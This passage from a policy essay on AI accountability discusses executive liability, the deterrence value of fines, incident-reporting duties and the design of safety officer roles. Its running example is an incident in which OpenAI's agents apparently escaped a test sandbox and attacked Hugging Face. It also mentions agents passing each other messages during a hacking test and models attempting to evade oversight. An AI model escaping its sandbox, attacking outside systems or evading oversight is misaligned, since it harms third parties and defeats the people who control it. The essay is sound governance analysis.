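Several separate decisions at OpenAI led to the Hugging Face attack, and each may have been reasonable given what the people who made it knew. In *Corporate Accountability for AI*, the corporate law scholar Petrin (2026) expects more harms of this kind, which arise from interactions between AI agents, company processes and people, and which nobody can trace to one person's wrongdoing. He would put the duties directly on the company. Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability*, thinks holding a human liable can be an adequate solution, but only if someone can identify a reckless or negligent individual.

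American prosecutors have found it difficult to hold individuals responsible for corporate crime even without AI. Garrett (2015), in *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat*, studied federal agreements from 2001 to 2014 in which prosecutors dropped or postponed charges against a company if it met certain conditions. Only 34 per cent came with charges against any individual. Of the people charged, 42 per cent received any jail time, and 15 per cent of the prosecutions ended in acquittal or dismissal. Very few of the prosecutions involved senior executives. Garrett concluded that prosecuting more individuals can't adequately replace prosecuting companies, though he wanted prosecutors to use company cases to reach the individuals responsible. The law professor Samuel Buell argues in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Sam Buell on the Responsibility Gap in Corporate Crime* that even an expanded responsible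 corporate officer doctrine would not close the responsibility gap.

Two recent proposals would not require finding a guilty person. One, by Slabe, would create a crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI system. Prosecutors would have to prove that the system caused harm above a set threshold and that the company had developed and deployed it, even if only internally. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. A trial would mostly be about the safeguards, and prosecutors would not need to show what any manager or AI was thinking.

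The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is model legislation that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as those that cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Unlike Anthony Aguirre's essay, it places liability on developers alone. It would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which killed nobody.

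The best answer to Petrin and Buell is that the named executive can be at fault without having made the fatal decision. Her duty could be to ensure that, before each dangerous test, somebody examines the evidence and decides whether to proceed, and that a record exists. If five teams each assumed that another had checked the sandbox, it may be hard to call any one team negligent, but the executive responsible for assigning the check plainly failed to do so.

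Petrin's forecast is similar. He thinks courts may eventually judge the remaining human managers solely by the systems and safeguards they put in place. In a related working paper, Petrin (2026) expects their personal fault to play "a marginal role" by then.

It is still unclear whether the responsible corporate officer doctrine is fair. *Responsible Shares and Shared Responsibility* (Sepinwall, 2014) defends it even for executives who may have lacked "consciousness of wrongdoing". That is easier to accept when the penalty is a modest fine than when it is years in prison.

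### No agreed standard to breach

An RO can consult a biosafety manual, but an AI executive has no equivalent manual for building a sandbox. If she can't find out in advance what the law requires, other executives may learn very little from her penalty. British banks face a similar problem. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Treasury Committee wanted guidance by the end of 2026 on how much assurance senior managers need about AI.

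Kierans and colleagues reply that courts have long judged conduct without an official standard. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owners breached their duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver, even though most tugboats had none. A radio cost little compared with the cargo the tug lost without one. The same reasoning would apply fairly well to the monitoring software that OpenAI already had but didn't run on its July tests. Kierans and colleagues also think voluntary guidance, such as the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, may already have legal weight as evidence of reasonable practice.

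The tugboat case was about who should pay for lost cargo. A court can fairly make a company pay for failing to meet a standard that the court sets afterwards, but imprisoning someone on that basis is much harder to justify. Until clearer standards exist, criminal penalties would therefore be better suited to lying, concealment and defying an order than to poor engineering.

Private bodies, rather than a legislature, could set the standards. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise such bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. An executive could then check her company against the certifier's rules. But the scheme is voluntary, and the protection covers misuse by customers, whereas OpenAI's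 agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests.

### Silence, refusals and insurance

Fear of prosecution could make a company less safe. Hasnas (2019), in *The Real Danger of the Responsibility Surplus*, argues that extending criminal liability to executives who took no part in a crime would probably increase corporate crime and slow efforts to build better company cultures. An executive who expects prosecutors to read her email might, for instance, ask staff to telephone instead. Without a written record, nobody could later reconstruct why a test went ahead, and the next team might repeat the mistake.

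The law can reward an executive for keeping good records. If liability depends on whether she took reasonable steps, her best evidence is a record of what she asked and what she did about the answers. Kierans and colleagues cite interviews in which judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear field confirmed that thorough governance records can significantly reduce an operator's liability. Some of these records will be defensive padding, as interviewees in British finance complained. Fisse's "reactive fault" offers another incentive by judging an organisation on how responsibly it reacts after it discovers wrongdoing. A company that found an escape, reported it and fixed the cause would then have an advantage over one that hid it.

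Braithwaite, who wants more accountability, partly supports Hasnas's scepticism about punishment. He finds little evidence that punishing companies deters them, and much stronger evidence for detecting offences and responding with a mix of measures that includes punishment. Money may therefore be better spent on inspectors who find problems than on prosecutors who seek longer sentences.

Able people might also refuse the post, though the evidence from British banks is mixed. Slabe helped introduce Australian offences under which officers can face up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a death at work. Australian companies still have directors, but we don't know who turned the job down. The risk seems greater in AI, where a good safety researcher can choose a research post with no personal liability. A narrow duty and a defence for taking reasonable steps would make the job easier to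 fill.

The most practical objection to fines is that indemnity or insurance may cover them. An indemnity is a promise by the company to cover the executive's loss, and many companies also buy insurance for their directors. Legislators can restrict both. British financial rules already forbid a bank from paying a fine that the regulator imposes on one of its employees. The Future of Life Institute's model law would similarly void contracts that require other businesses to indemnify a frontier developer.

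A ban from the industry avoids the problem because insurance cannot give the executive her job back. According to National Law Review, the government sought to exclude the three Purdue executives from federal health programmes on the basis of their guilty pleas, although they had not admitted knowing about the misconduct. A ban on running a frontier developer could work the same way, though it would be harsh on someone who had known nothing.

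### What a penalty is worth

In the simplest model of deterrence, the expected penalty is the chance of a sanction multiplied by its size. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, the same share as a $100 fine for someone earning $50,000.

The AI Kill Switch Act's maximum penalty is much heavier. A company that failed to comply with an emergency shutdown order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum would take 4 per cent of the year's revenue each day, or all of it in 25 days.

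The table's numbers for individuals are invented, including the 2 and 20 per cent chances of a sanction. The executive earns $2 million a year and faces a $500,000 fine, 90 per cent of which the indemnity covers. Garrett's figures don't show the real chances of a sanction, because they cover only companies that had already reached an agreement with prosecutors and leave out everything that went undetected.

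| Penalty (illustrative, except the size of the company fine) | Expected cost at a 2% chance | Expected cost at a 20% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million fine on a company with $500 million in revenue | $20,000, or 0.004% of revenue | $200,000, or 0.04% of revenue |
| $500,000 personal fine, uninsured | $10,000, or 0.5% of pay | $100,000, or 5% of pay |
| The same personal fine, 90% indemnified | $1,000, or 0.05% of pay | $10,000, or 0.5% of pay |

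As a share of income, the uninsured personal fine is 125 times as large as the company's. The indemnity removes most of that difference. An indemnified executive with a 20 per cent chance of a fine expects to lose $10,000, the same as an uninsured one with a 2 per cent chance. Even if a regulator spent heavily to make sanctions ten times as likely, a 90 per cent indemnity would cancel the effect. If the company covered the entire fine, the executive would expect to lose nothing, however often the regulator succeeded.

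The company can't reimburse a prison sentence as it can a fine. Suppose the executive would give up $5 million to avoid a year in prison. A 2 per cent chance of that sentence then has an expected cost of $100,000, the same as a 20 per cent chance of the uninsured fine. The company could still raise her salary in advance to compensate for the risk, as the drug companies presumably did for their vice-presidents.

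This model leaves out several factors. A public finding can end a career even if the fine is small. Penalties often come years late, and people confident that their system is safe will put the chance of a disaster near zero. Some executives would be careful without any penalty. The model also omits competition. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, points out that a developer that slows down to invest in safety bears the cost alone, while the benefits go to society at large. Finally, the model doesn't cover a disaster that bankrupts the developer, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines.

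### Why a duty to report may work better than a guarantee

The totals in the table can mislead for another reason. A penalty changes an executive's behaviour only to the extent that being careful lowers her chance of receiving it. If she is equally likely to be fined whether or not she is careful, even a very large fine gives her no reason to take care.

Suppose the law made an executive guarantee that agents never escape from a test. With the same invented $500,000 fine, a careless executive might have a 20 per cent chance of paying it and a careful one 15 per cent, because some flaws are unknown to everybody. Care would cut her expected fine from $100,000 to $75,000, saving her $25,000. Now suppose the law only required her to report an escape within a week of discovering it. If she reports on time, her chance of a fine is close to zero. If she hides the escape and has a 20 per cent chance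 of exposure, her expected fine is $100,000. Reporting would therefore save her about $100,000, four times what care saves her under the guarantee. Other numbers would give a different ratio, but an executive can nearly always report an escape she knows about, while even a careful one can miss the flaw that causes it.

A breach of a reporting duty is also easier to prove. The regulator needs the dates of the discovery and the report, and doesn't have to show what a well-built sandbox looks like. PYMNTS reports that Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require AI companies to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain dangerous incidents, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight. As reported, the duty falls on the company, but a law could also require a named person to send the notice.

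The two duties can also conflict. If an executive has guaranteed that no agent will escape, reporting an escape means admitting that she broke her guarantee. The American RO is in roughly this position. An AI law could avoid the problem by protecting the named executive's honest reports, as Canada's pathogen law generally does for licence holders and workers.

A reporting duty needs clear categories of incidents. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, which concluded that the new state AI laws arguably didn't require a report of the Hugging Face incident. If so, a named official would not have had to report it either. The reporting period should start when staff know the relevant facts, whatever they call them, so that they can't delay a report by putting off a "discovery".

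Incident reports can help other developers, although they don't fix anything by themselves and a regulator with too few technical staff might file them without acting on them. Krishnan reported that METR's Chris Painter asked senators for more public information about such incidents because the wider industry could learn from them. An engineer configuring a sandbox now would find that information much more useful than a penalty imposed on one executive three years later.

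### An officer, a chief executive or both

In a hypothetical case, a developer's agents have just escaped from a hacking test. The security team has fixed one flaw, and the researchers want to restart on Monday.

In the first design, the law requires an expert safety officer but gives her no control over the budget. She understands the logs and notices that the agents were sending each other messages, which the fix doesn't address. She asks for two more weeks and better monitoring. The head of research refuses, because the delay would use too much computing time. She can tell the regulator, at some risk to her career, but she can't stop the test.

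In the second design, the chief executive certifies that the company's controls work. *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) proposes such personal certification, backed by independent audits and an oversight body. A chief executive can fund a two-week delay without asking anyone. But she may not know about the messages, and if she signs only once a year, she may not hear about the test at all. After an accident, she can argue that her staff misled her, as Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth did successfully.

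The third design combines the other two. The officer can pause a dangerous test and must report escapes to the regulator. If she thinks a restart is unsafe, she sends the chief executive a written warning. The chief executive must then either pay for the repair or overrule the officer in writing, with reasons, and send the regulator a copy. The chief executive can no longer claim that nobody told her, and the officer doesn't have to take the blame for a decision she opposed.

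| Feature | Expert officer without budget control | Chief executive who certifies | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside approval | Useful, because a regulator can assess expertise | Possible, as in British banking, but the regulator would be judging a company's choice of leader | The regulator approves the officer and must hear the reasons for any dismissal |
| Authority to act | Weak | Strong | The officer can pause a test, and the chief executive controls the money |
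| Duty to report | Strong, if staff must tell her about incidents | Weak, if statements are annual | The officer reports incidents, and the chief executive answers warnings |
| Personal penalty | Fair for hiding or delaying a report, unfair for a repair she couldn't fund | Fair for a statement she knew was false, but knowledge is hard to prove | Each answers for her own task, and the warning helps to prove knowledge |
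| Undiminished duty on the company | Essential, or the officer becomes a scapegoat | Still needed, because she may leave before harm appears | Essential, because the company now has two people to blame |

None of the designs automatically preserves the company's own duties, so the statute would have to provide that naming people doesn't reduce those duties.

Having both posts creates two problems. An anxious officer could protect herself by sending the chief executive a warning about everything, and a chief executive who receives forty warnings a week will stop reading them. The law could limit formal warnings to a few events, such as an escape, a test without safeguards or a restart after either. The officer would also work for the person she was warning. Requiring the regulator to hear her account before the company could dismiss her would give her some protection, but it wouldn't stop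 colleagues from leaving her out of meetings.
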